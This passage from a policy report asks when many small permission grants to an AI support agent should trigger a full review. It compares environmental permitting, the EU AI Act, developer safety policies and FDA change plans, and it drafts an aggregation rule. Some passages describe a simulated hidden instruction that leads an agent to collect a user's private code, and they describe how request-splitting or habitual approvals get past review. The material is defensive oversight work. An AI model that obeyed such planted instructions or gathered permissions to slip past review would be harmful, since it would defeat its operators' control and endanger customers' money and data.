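At EPA's second step, a decrease has to be enforceable by the time construction begins and roughly as significant for public health as the increase it offsets. An owner also gets no credit for giving up capacity the plant never used. A company could apply all three conditions to an agent's permissions. Lowering the agent's refund limit could offset another permission to move money, but reducing its automatic replies could not. Refusing credit for unused permissions would stop teams from requesting unnecessary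 access just to trade it later, although removing unused access is still worthwhile.

Since 2020 EPA has also let owners subtract decreases at the first step, where those conditions don't apply. Environmental groups petitioned the agency to reconsider. They were concerned, according to EPA (2024), that the decreases might not result from the project, might come at a different time from the increases, or might not happen or last.

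The D.C. Circuit upheld the change in July 2026, in a decision reproduced in FindLaw's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. In the court's example of how owners might exploit it, the threshold is 40 tons and a plant makes three changes. The first adds 30 tons, the second adds 60 and the third removes 25.

| How the owner groups the changes | Size of each project | Goes to the second step? |
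|---|---|---|
| All separate | +30, +60, −25 | Yes, the 60-ton change |
| The second with the third | +30, +35 | No |
| All three together | +65 | Yes |

The plant emits 65 tons more in every case, but with the middle grouping the owner avoids a full permit. EPA had raised the possibility of such artificial grouping in 2018, but considered it less of a danger than artificial splitting. It also thought that counting decreases might encourage owners to make reductions they would otherwise skip. The court was satisfied that EPA could act against owners who grouped unrelated changes, and called the "substantially related" test "far from toothless", even though it is not a binding rule.

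A running total avoids this problem because the sum is the same however the requester groups the changes. The company would still have to prevent teams from claiming credit for removals that haven't happened yet. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, is building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant. It avoided a full permit by counting future decreases from older units, but the old and new units can both run until those decreases happen. The court left open whether a decrease can come too late to count in a particular case. Liskow & Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026) advises plants to keep checking the timing. The company should withdraw an agent's old permission before the new one takes effect.

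*EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) describes a separate EPA proposal from May 2026 that would let owners build parts of a plant that produce no emissions before they get a permit. The proposal would not affect these calculations.

### Spreading authority across agents

If the company keeps a separate total for each agent, a team can divide the six grants among several agents. Two wouldn't be enough, because the grants total 19 points and one agent would have to hold at least 10. Three would be enough if one read accounts and sent replies (5 points), another issued refunds (7), and a third edited payout details and ran overnight (7). If the agents pass work to each other, together they can do most of what the original agent could do alone.

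An owner can't avoid New Source Review by putting new equipment in a different building on the same site. EPA counts all the equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industry, stands on adjoining or neighbouring land and is under common control. For oil and gas production, separate sites count as neighbouring only if they are close together and share equipment.

A company could similarly give several agents one total if they do the same kind of work, answer to the same team and share accounts or pass tasks to each other. All three support agents would then count together. Common control alone would be too broad a test, because the company controls every agent it runs. A single total for all of them would pass 10 points almost immediately, even if most of the agents were unrelated.

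## What existing AI and software rules count as one change

Lawmakers, regulators and AI developers have also written rules about when a changed AI system needs a new review. Most of these rules cover a product or a model, not an agent's permissions. But writing them raised the same questions as writing an aggregation rule, including what to compare a change with and whether small changes count together.

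### The EU's "substantial modification"

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must first put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a later "substantial modification" makes the system a new one in law, so it needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

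A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the deadline for job screening and other listed uses has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The definition refers to "a change" and does not mention adding several together, but its baseline is the initial assessment, not the previous version. CERRE offers a rule of thumb from the EU product law behind the Act: a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. On that reading, several small changes can add up to a substantial one. Suppose a provider's assessment allows a screening tool's error rates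 for men and women to differ by up to 3 percentage points, and the difference starts at 1 point. If each retraining adds 1 point, the third brings the difference to 4 points, which is outside the assessment. A provider who compared each version only with the previous one would find a 1-point increase each time and could miss this.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video. Together these changes are probably substantial. CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as using the tool for every vacancy, retraining it on the past year's applications or lowering the score an applicant needs. It considers these one at a time, so a retailer that made all of them over a year would not know whether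 to count them together.

A provider can avoid some new assessments by planning ahead. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, as long as they stay within the limits assessed. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later changes.

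In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. CERRE suggests that the guidelines cover added tools, new data sources, weaker safeguards and changes to human oversight. That list would include both ways an agent's authority grows, by gaining abilities and by needing fewer approvals.

### Agents without an assessed baseline

The support agent in the running example is probably not high-risk under the Act, because issuing refunds is not among the listed uses. The company would therefore have no conformity assessment to compare the agent with.

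The company could still borrow the test by treating its 1 March review as the initial assessment. It would then probably need a new review on 2 April, because letting the agent send replies without approval removes human oversight that the first reviewers relied on. The running total is only 5 points that day and does not reach 10 until 15 May. But under this test, removing almost any approval could trigger a full review unless the first review had planned for it.

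A general-purpose assistant might start doing work that counts as high-risk without anyone having decided to use it for that. For example, a company might give one to all its staff, and the supplier might later add the ability to plan and use tools. Once the assistant can reach the company's internal systems, it might start comparing job candidates. CERRE notes that the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose fits this case badly because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose.

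In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticise the Act more broadly. They argue that a company that connects an open model to a live database fundamentally changes what the system can do, but that the Act does not make clear who is responsible for the results. They also argue that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable. This does not rule out reviewing permissions, because a reviewer can start from what the agent's credentials allow.

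Even a well-defined baseline can miss changes in how systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One gives each surgical patient a risk score. A second uses that score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor makes a planned update that improves the scores for elderly patients. But the other vendors validated their systems with the old scores, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. A running total of permissions would also miss this, because no system has gained a permission.

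### Counting computing power

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The count is cumulative, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become the provider of the modified version. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A company that retrains a model four times, using 10% of the original computing power each time, uses 40% in total, but each round is well below a third. The one-third threshold alone does not determine whether the rounds count as one modification or four. By analogy, the end-result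 test would combine them if the company had planned them as stages of one project, while a running total would combine them regardless.

Computing power is a poor measure of an agent's authority, because connecting an unchanged model to a payment system gives the agent more authority without any training.

### What AI developers promise to reassess

Anthropic once had an explicit rule for accumulated change. Its October 2024 safety policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one comprehensively assessed. A model met that standard if its *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had increased fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute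 and every three months of fine-tuning.

Because Anthropic measured from the last assessed model, small steps multiplied. Three successive models, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, would reach

1.6³ ≈ 4.1

times the baseline and trigger an assessment, although no single step came close to fourfold. The six-month trigger covered improvements that used little extra computing power. These assessments could have serious consequences. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

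The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies mainly on a schedule. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and some used only internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

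This baseline can move with each release. Suppose Anthropic releases five models, each slightly more capable than the last. If it has analysed only the first, the fifth may be far enough ahead to need its own analysis. But if it publishes a risk analysis with every release, each model is compared only with the one before it, and the extra requirement never applies. This is less worrying than letting routine sign-offs reset an agent's baseline, because each analysis examines a whole model and the regular report still covers all five.

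For models that Anthropic uses internally, a significant increase in certain risks, including the risk that a model sabotages its work, triggers a new analysis. The policy's description of dangerous systems includes "extensive access to sensitive assets", so giving an internal agent much wider access might count as raising the risk. A customer who connects Claude to a payment system would not trigger a new analysis.

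OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closer to covering permissions. It applied to significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, including major new features, if those changes meant an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied. It also covered small updates that turned out to make a model much more capable. But these promises covered OpenAI's own decisions, not the access that customers gave its models.

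### Approving the whole path first

US medical-device makers can get a series of changes approved before they make any of them. A law enacted in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. The agency explained what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

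- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, and whether software will make them automatically.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

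The 2024 edition recommends testing changes individually and together. It also recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, so that a series of small declines would show up.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan covers and changes that need a new application.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
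| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Claiming to predict an emergency before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Using more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a thermal camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
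| Feeding-tube checks on X-rays | Detecting misplaced tubes more often | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

The alarm's maker discovers the new ability by accident while retraining the model for another purpose. Although the model works as well as before, the maker cannot advertise the prediction because the plan includes no way to test it. In the ventilator example, the maker plans the change but does not follow the approved method.

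Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. Departing from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes a study covering 2023 to 2025 in which most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use a plan.

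### How a plan replaces later adding up

With an aggregation rule, a reviewer adds a new change to earlier ones. With a change control plan, the reviewer examines the combined result before the first change happens, so nobody has to add the planned changes together later. Applied to permissions, this has a useful mathematical property. Let B be an agent's baseline permissions, A all the permissions in a plan, and X the ones the company has granted so far. Adding permissions never removes an outcome from R, the set of outcomes that the agent can reach. Therefore, for every X ⊆ A,

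R(B ∪ X) ⊆ R(B ∪ A).

If the reviewer finds that granting the whole plan can't lead to an unacceptable outcome, granting only part of it can't either. The company can therefore make the grants in any order or stop halfway. For a plan with six permissions, one review covers all 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations.

The argument assumes that the reviewer's rules are complete and that the plan only adds permissions. If the plan also adds safeguards, such as an alert for unusual refunds, the agent could be more dangerous halfway through than at the end. The FDA recommends assessing each change separately as well as the total, which would help catch this.

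In the running example, if the company followed the FDA's limit on intended use, a plan approved on 1 March could not cover refunds, because the agent's original purpose was to draft replies. But the company could hold a full review on 20 April, when the team first asks to let the agent handle refunds, and approve the later steps in advance. The refund limit might rise from $50 to $200 after staff have checked 500 refunds and corrected fewer than 1% of them. After another 500 refunds that meet the same standard, the agent could issue refunds without approval. The reviewers would examine the final version of the agent on 20 April, before it had all that authority.

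This resembles the automatic promotion rule discussed under the binding-commitment test, but the review covers the tests as well as the permissions. If the team changed how it counted mistakes, it would need approval again, like the ventilator's maker.

Grant 5, which lets the agent edit payout details, would fall outside the plan. When a device maker applies for an unplanned change, the FDA wants a summary of the planned changes already made so that it understands the current device, but it does not intend to review those changes again. The company could similarly require the request for grant 5 to list everything the agent can already do. The approver would then see that the agent can issue refunds on its own, which makes grant 5 dangerous. Without that list, a plan could hide the accumulation of permissions, because earlier ones would no longer count toward the running total.

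### Guidance written for agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets no threshold for accumulated grants in its advice on agent permissions. It recommends automated scans, weekly work on the problems they find, and an alert whenever an agent's permissions change. It also recommends that people review permissions periodically, and more often for agents with broad or sensitive access.

Much of this work is meant to find permissions that an agent doesn't use. That would reveal little about the support agent if it regularly used all six of its grants. Six alerts would also show the security team the same small changes that the approvers saw. The periodic review is more promising, because AWS wants reviewers to ask whether an agent's access still matches its role. If the company held one every three months, the review on 1 June would come 17 days after the agent gained the power to issue refunds without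 approval. The next, on 1 September, would come 12 weeks after it gained access to payout details. Regular reviews can find any kind of accumulated access, but often only after the agent has had time to use it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, and its limits on agents and approval checkpoints don't require an organisation to add later permission grants together. An organisation could partly achieve this by writing the limits into its first risk assessment and requiring a full review before anyone exceeds them.

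The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify AI agents and authorise their actions. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which did not require cumulative or regular review. NIST's general AI risk framework calls for testing and evaluation throughout a system's life, but Osmond and Jego note that it does not define agents separately. They doubt that such testing can validate an agent that may take different steps each time it does a task. Testing can still reveal common failures, but a company would have to review the agent's permissions separately.

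The next table compares the rules and guidance that specify when to review a change or a system.

| Rule or guidance | What triggers a review | Baseline | Treatment of successive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Initial conformity assessment | No explicit adding up, but small changes can together exceed what the assessment covered |
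| EU guidelines, modified general-purpose models | A modification that uses over a third of the original computing power | Original model | Depends on what counts as one modification |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements | Last model comprehensively assessed | Counted together |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable public model | Models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Covered by the regular report |
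| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the plan | Authorised device and plan | Planned changes assessed together in advance |
| AWS advice | A schedule based on risk | The agent's current role and recent activity | Regular review, with no cumulative threshold |

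## A combined rule, its costs, and expiring permissions as an alternative

None of these rules specifies when several small grants to one agent need a full review, so a company that wants such a rule has to write its own. The draft below was written for this report and draws on the tax tests and on regulators' methods of adding up small changes, but no court, regulator or company has adopted it. Its 10-point threshold comes from the running example.

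### A draft rule in six clauses

1. Commitments: Before making a grant, the approver adds its points to those of any later grants that the company has promised to an outsider, that will take effect unless someone stops them, or that are practically certain to follow. If the sum reaches 10, a full review comes first. The same applies before the company signs a contract or adopts a policy that would commit it to future grants.
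2. Related grants: Two permissions are related if either would be pointless, or much less useful, without the other. The company counts related permissions together even if different agents hold them, and holds a full review if they reach 10 points. If several permissions are just technical parts of one ability, it scores the ability once.
3. Forbidden combinations: Whatever the points, the company holds a full review before an agent, or a group of agents that pass work to each other, gains the power to
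   - read private data, read messages from outsiders and write to outsiders without approval;
   - change where money goes and send money without approval; or
   - send money without approval while nobody is supervising.
4. Running total: The company holds a full review before any grant that would bring an agent's total to 10 points. The total includes every grant still in force that no full review has cleared, whoever made it and for whatever reason.
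5. Splitting: If records prove that someone divided a change to avoid a full review, the company reviews the whole planned change at once, including parts that nobody has requested yet.
6. Planned series: A team may ask for a full review of a series in advance. Grants that follow the approved plan do not count toward the running total.

For a single agent, the running total already includes every related grant and every piece of a split request, so the clause on related grants is mainly useful when a team spreads permissions over several agents. The splitting clause lets the company act before the total reaches 10 and gives it grounds for discipline. The splitting clause also counts permissions that nobody has requested yet, which is reasonable when the requester's own records list them but would be unfair if the reviewer only suspected a plan.

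### The six grants under the draft

The next table takes each clause alone and gives the date on which it would first require a full review of the support agent.

| Clause | First full review | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Never, or 1 April if the company adopts the automatic promotion rule | Nothing commits the company on 10 March, but the promotion rule would commit it to 10 points |
| Related grants | 8 June, or never | Account access and refunds score 9; payout details bring them to 13 if the approver considers them related |
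| Forbidden combinations | 2 April | The agent can read tickets and accounts, and could now write to customers without approval |
| Running total | 15 May | The total reaches 12 |
| Splitting | The day someone finds proof | With no proof, or no splitting, it never applies |

Suppose a manager's notes from February describe how to keep all six requests below 10 points. If someone finds the notes on 20 April, the splitting clause requires a review that day, even though the agent has only 8 of the plan's 19 points.

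When the company applies all the clauses together, an early review can prevent a later one by resetting the count. Suppose there is no promotion rule or proof of splitting, and each review clears everything the agent can do by the end of that day.

| Date | Points not yet cleared | Full review? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 2 | No |
| 2 April | 5 | Yes, for the first forbidden combination |
| 20 April | 3 | No |
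| 15 May | 7 | No |
| 8 June | 11 | Yes, for the running total and for combining refunds with payout details |
| 1 July | 3 | Yes, for unapproved refunds with nobody supervising |

The company now holds three full reviews instead of none. The weak point is 15 May, when a routine sign-off lets the agent issue refunds without approval. The running total alone would have triggered a full review then, but the April review had cleared 5 of the 12 points. A company that wants to examine every agent before it can spend money without approval could add that ability to the third clause, which would mean a fourth review here.

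### Who reviews, and what happens meanwhile

The reviewer should not belong to the team that wants the permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, has an "accountable risk owner" approve an agent's initial authority and any later expansion. Under the draft rule, the risk owner would also consult everyone who approved an earlier grant, since each may know about only part of the agent's authority. The playbook recommends agreeing in advance on who settles disagreements between the risk owner and the person running the agent.

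The playbook is stricter than the draft in one respect. It treats any expansion of an agent's tools, autonomy or authority as a controlled change that needs new evidence, so all six grants would need some evaluation. It sets no points threshold and has no rule for adding grants together.

During the review, the company should withhold the new permission and normally keep the earlier ones in force. On 8 June, for example, the agent can keep issuing refunds but cannot edit payout details. Suspending everything would interrupt work the company has already accepted and give teams a reason to hide changes. If the company discovers that an agent already has a forbidden combination, it should suspend the permission whose removal breaks the combination with the least disruption. It should suspend more if it suspects fraud, or if the agent could do something irreversible before the review ends.

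Suspending an agent mid-task carries its own risk. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored from a saved state may repeat a request in slightly different words, so the outside system treats it as new. A refund agent could therefore pay the same customer twice. Staff should check which refunds went through before restarting it.

Whether to re-examine past work depends on when the company notices the problem. If it holds the review on 8 June, before the agent can edit payout details, there are no past uses of the combination to check. If it misses that review and finds the mistake on 1 August, the agent will have had the combination for 54 days. Staff should then find every refund that followed a change of payout details in that period and contact those customers. They need not check refunds to unchanged accounts unless they find fraud.

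This requires records that link each action to the permission behind it. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of its 435 works offered any way to undo an agent's changes. None tested whether an agent's outside actions could be reversed after the authority for them had lapsed.

The baseline should reset only after a full review, and only for the permissions reviewed. If the reviewer approves refunds up to $100 instead of $200, the lower limit becomes the baseline. The World Economic Forum recommends recording an agent's version, configuration and authority when it goes live. The company could update that record after each full review and measure later grants against it.

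### Asking once for a planned series

The sixth clause adapts the FDA's predetermined change control plans. A manager who already wants all six permissions on 10 March could ask for one full review instead of three. The request would list the permissions, the tests the agent must pass before receiving each one, and a final date.

Unlike a ban on splitting, the single review gives the manager a practical reason to disclose the plan. It has the same limits as an early review of a promotion rule, so the reviewer could approve the first three grants and ask to see results before deciding on the rest. Approval should also lapse if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

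### What the rule would cost

Teams could not always predict when they would need a full review. A request form can show the running total and the forbidden combinations, but approvers must still judge what counts as "practically certain" or "much less useful", and two approvers may judge the same request differently. A short written explanation of each decision would help later teams, but it would also show them how to avoid the rule.

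Some reviews would cover harmless groups of permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested rules against certain combinations of permissions at the fictional company from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. One rule stopped an agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests. Noyan first applied the rules to all the permissions each department's agents were allowed to hold. The rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks: 6% of the engineering department's tasks, 22% of the security department's and 31% of the data analysts'. The other three departments lost none. Only one of the 57 tasks needed both halves of the combination that blocked it.

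Under the draft rule, those teams would face a review rather than a failed task, which is a smaller burden. The review would also have some value, because an agent that holds both permissions but normally uses only one can still use both if an attacker takes control of it. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when a task tries to use it after the first, but has not tested this.

More reviews also tire reviewers. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can become routine approvals. It recommends rotating approvers and testing them on cases with known answers. But a new approver is less likely to remember what the agent received in April, so the running total and the list of current permissions would have to make up for that.

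People make poor permission decisions even before they tire. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people 20 questions each about what an imagined personal assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. The researchers raised the subject of privacy beforehand and put a warning on every question, but no participant decided appropriately about every item of data, and 97% shared too much at least once. Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still did so more than a third of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

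The study took about 18 minutes, so tiredness probably doesn't explain these mistakes. The participants made decisions about personal data in invented situations, and a trained reviewer might do better. But the results are a reason to give reviewers fewer decisions and more information about each.

Wu and colleagues also tried to automate some of these decisions. Their predictor combined a language model, which saw a person's earlier answers, with a system that learned from people who had answered similarly. It matched participants' standing choices ("always share" or "never share") 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person and 77.7% with one to four.

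A company could use a similar predictor for routine requests and leave only the full reviews to its reviewers. But the predictor learned what people would choose, including when they shared too much. A predictor trained on the decisions of an approver who says yes out of habit would learn to approve requests the same way. It would also need the agent's other permissions as an input to detect a dangerous combination, because it judges one request at a time.

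Finally, teams might respond to the rule by making larger first requests. If the support team had asked on 1 March for everything it might ever need, one review would have covered it all and no later grant would have added points. That is better than six unexamined steps, but the agent would hold permissions for months before using them. People already ask for far more access than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The clause on planned series gives teams less reason to make large first requests, because they can get later permissions approved without receiving them early. The company could also withdraw any permission that an agent hasn't used for, say, 60 days.

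### Permissions that end with the task

A critic could reply that the company could avoid the problem the draft rule manages, because permissions accumulate only when they outlast the work that required them. If the support agent received access to one customer's account for one ticket, and lost it when the ticket closed, its permissions would not accumulate. The company would not need a look-back period or have to ask what a manager intended in March. An attacker who took control of the agent between tickets would find very little to use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) supports part of this view, arguing that permissions need continuous validation and automated revocation.

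Few systems work this way. *Always-On Agents* reported a lack of ways to revoke permissions or let them expire. Only 72 of the 435 works it surveyed dealt with an agent's authority at all, and almost none offered a way to check afterwards whether an action had current authority behind it. The survey covers research more than products. Michael and Roesner, who compared the two, also found that few research systems let users edit or revoke earlier permissions. Most of the five commercial agents they examined did, though users still have to remember to do it.

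Noyan's evaluation is the most direct test of issuing permissions by task. The invented company has six departments and 15 possible permissions. An agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

- the department's agents may hold it;
- a classifier (a small AI model) predicts from the written task that the agent will need it; and
- it doesn't complete a forbidden combination.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100. Each of the 15 permissions had a risk weight from 1 to 3, for a total of 31. Noyan measured how much of that total the system removed from an agent that would otherwise hold all 15 permissions. Department limits alone removed an average of 8.65 points per task, or 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised this to 26.15, or 84.4%. Banning the forbidden combinations then removed nothing more, because the classifier never allowed one.

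The 84.4% figure overstates how well the system works, because most tasks need only two to four permissions, so any strict system will remove a lot, and because the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs. In 23% of the test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan's standard for practical use, set before the experiment, required that this happen in fewer than 10% of tasks and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) be at least 90%. No version met both conditions. An AI model wrote the tasks, and all of them were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a task description written to deceive it.

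Longer jobs are harder still, because *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which set out the design, assumes that a task's needs will not grow. It gives an example that breaks this assumption, in which an agent starts by reading a fault report, then finds that it has to inspect the program's code, and then has to run the code. The classifier uses only the original request, so the company must either let the agent get stuck or grant the extra permissions at the start, in case it needs them.

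### A budget for extra access

Parkinson and colleagues' "elastic least privilege" would let a task's permissions grow, at a price. An agent permanently holds a small set of permissions and can borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved. Each loan expires. In their example, permission to read something lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to change it up to 20. While the agent holds a loan, it pays from a budget that refills slowly:

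cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1/(1 − φ).

Here w measures how powerful each borrowed permission is (1 for reading, 3 for writing), and h is an amount added for repeated requests. φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the agent has already touched in its current session. The main combination is the lethal trifecta, except that its third part covers changing something as well as sending information out.

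Suppose a programming agent has read messages from strangers, which is one of the three parts. Then φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, so the system charges 1.5 units a minute for reading some public code. Borrowing permission to change the code as well adds a second part, which raises s to 3 and the charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The system always refuses the third part.

The agent can see these costs when it plans. In a simulated repair, it borrows permission to read the code, then six minutes later borrows permission to change it. It returns both after another six minutes. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request, while borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

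In a second simulation, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets into eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and the system blocks it from publishing anything. The owner sees one request covering 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers only to illustrate their untested proposal, and they don't know whether agents would take the costs into account. The protection also depends on every route to a permission passing through the system, and a login stored inside a tool could bypass it.

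The three parts still count after a permission expires, because the agent remembers what it has read. This would be especially useful for the support agent, which couldn't wait for its access to a customer's account to lapse and then email what it had read to someone else in the same session.

The same feature would stop much of the agent's ordinary work. Tickets are untrusted messages and accounts are sensitive data, so once the agent had read both, it couldn't send the customer an answer. Parkinson and colleagues would allow exceptions that the owner approves one at a time, but for the support team that would mean going back to how it worked in March, when staff sent every reply.

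### What can still grow

Expiry also addresses only part of the problem of unneeded permissions. *CreepScope* (2026) replayed 12 constructed workflows under four policies on how long permissions last. At each step, it counted one unit for every permission the agent held but had no further use for. With full access, agents averaged 104.33 units. Only 13 of these came from permissions they had finished using. The other 91.33 came from permissions they never needed, and the remedy for those is to grant fewer permissions at the start.

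Someone also has to decide what each kind of task includes, and that decision can expand in small steps, as it did in the invented company. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* compared the 600 tasks with the department limits and found that 46 needed a permission that the department's agents could not hold. Most of these tasks seemed realistic, so the limits grew. Three departments gained access to email, the finance department gained an issue tracker, and the data analysts gained web requests. In two other cases, staff were instead told to do the work differently. Each addition was sensible, but the analysts' agents could now both query the database and make web requests. The company forbids that combination in every other department, so the later evaluation had to make an exception for the analysts' agents.

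Elastic least privilege formalizes this kind of growth. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. It also suggests removing permanent permissions that the agent doesn't use. Frequent use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time, so the owner has to approve each change. The owner is then in the same position as the people who approved the support agent's six grants.

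Habit can also make expiry ineffective. If the support agent handles 100 tickets a day and needs three permissions for each, a person or a program has to make 300 decisions a day. A person would soon approve them without looking, or choose an option that approves all future requests. If software decides, the agent can in effect do whatever the software will approve. A permission that expires every evening and returns automatically every morning is permanent for most purposes. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that, in agents already on the market, users' consent could outlast the situation that justified it, and that matching consent to requests more precisely reduced the problem but did not remove it.

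An agent's memory is harder to expire than its access. *Always-On Agents* notes that a stored preference can fill in the details of a later action without the user noticing, and that an agent can reuse a procedure that worked once in a situation where it no longer fits. The support agent might save a note that customers with closed accounts need new payout details. Its access ends with the ticket, but the next time a refund fails, it immediately asks for the same permission and uses the note to explain why. Users may not know that such notes exist. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memories stored by real systems, 96% of which the systems had created without the user asking.

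Expiring permissions would still make the support agent safer. If the agent could act only on the account of the customer whose ticket was open, a fraudster who misled it about one ticket could not get it to act on other customers' accounts. This is a good reason to use expiring permissions for payout details and refunds, where mistakes are expensive and each job is short.

The company would also need to apply the draft rule to whatever the agent can obtain without asking a person. Suppose the company replaces the six grants with a standard set of permissions for refund tickets, and the team expands that set one permission at a time between March and July. Every permission expires when its ticket closes, but the agent gets all six again when the next ticket opens. It can then change a customer's payout details and send a refund there at night. To calculate the running total, the company should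 therefore compare the current set with the one reviewers examined in the last full review.
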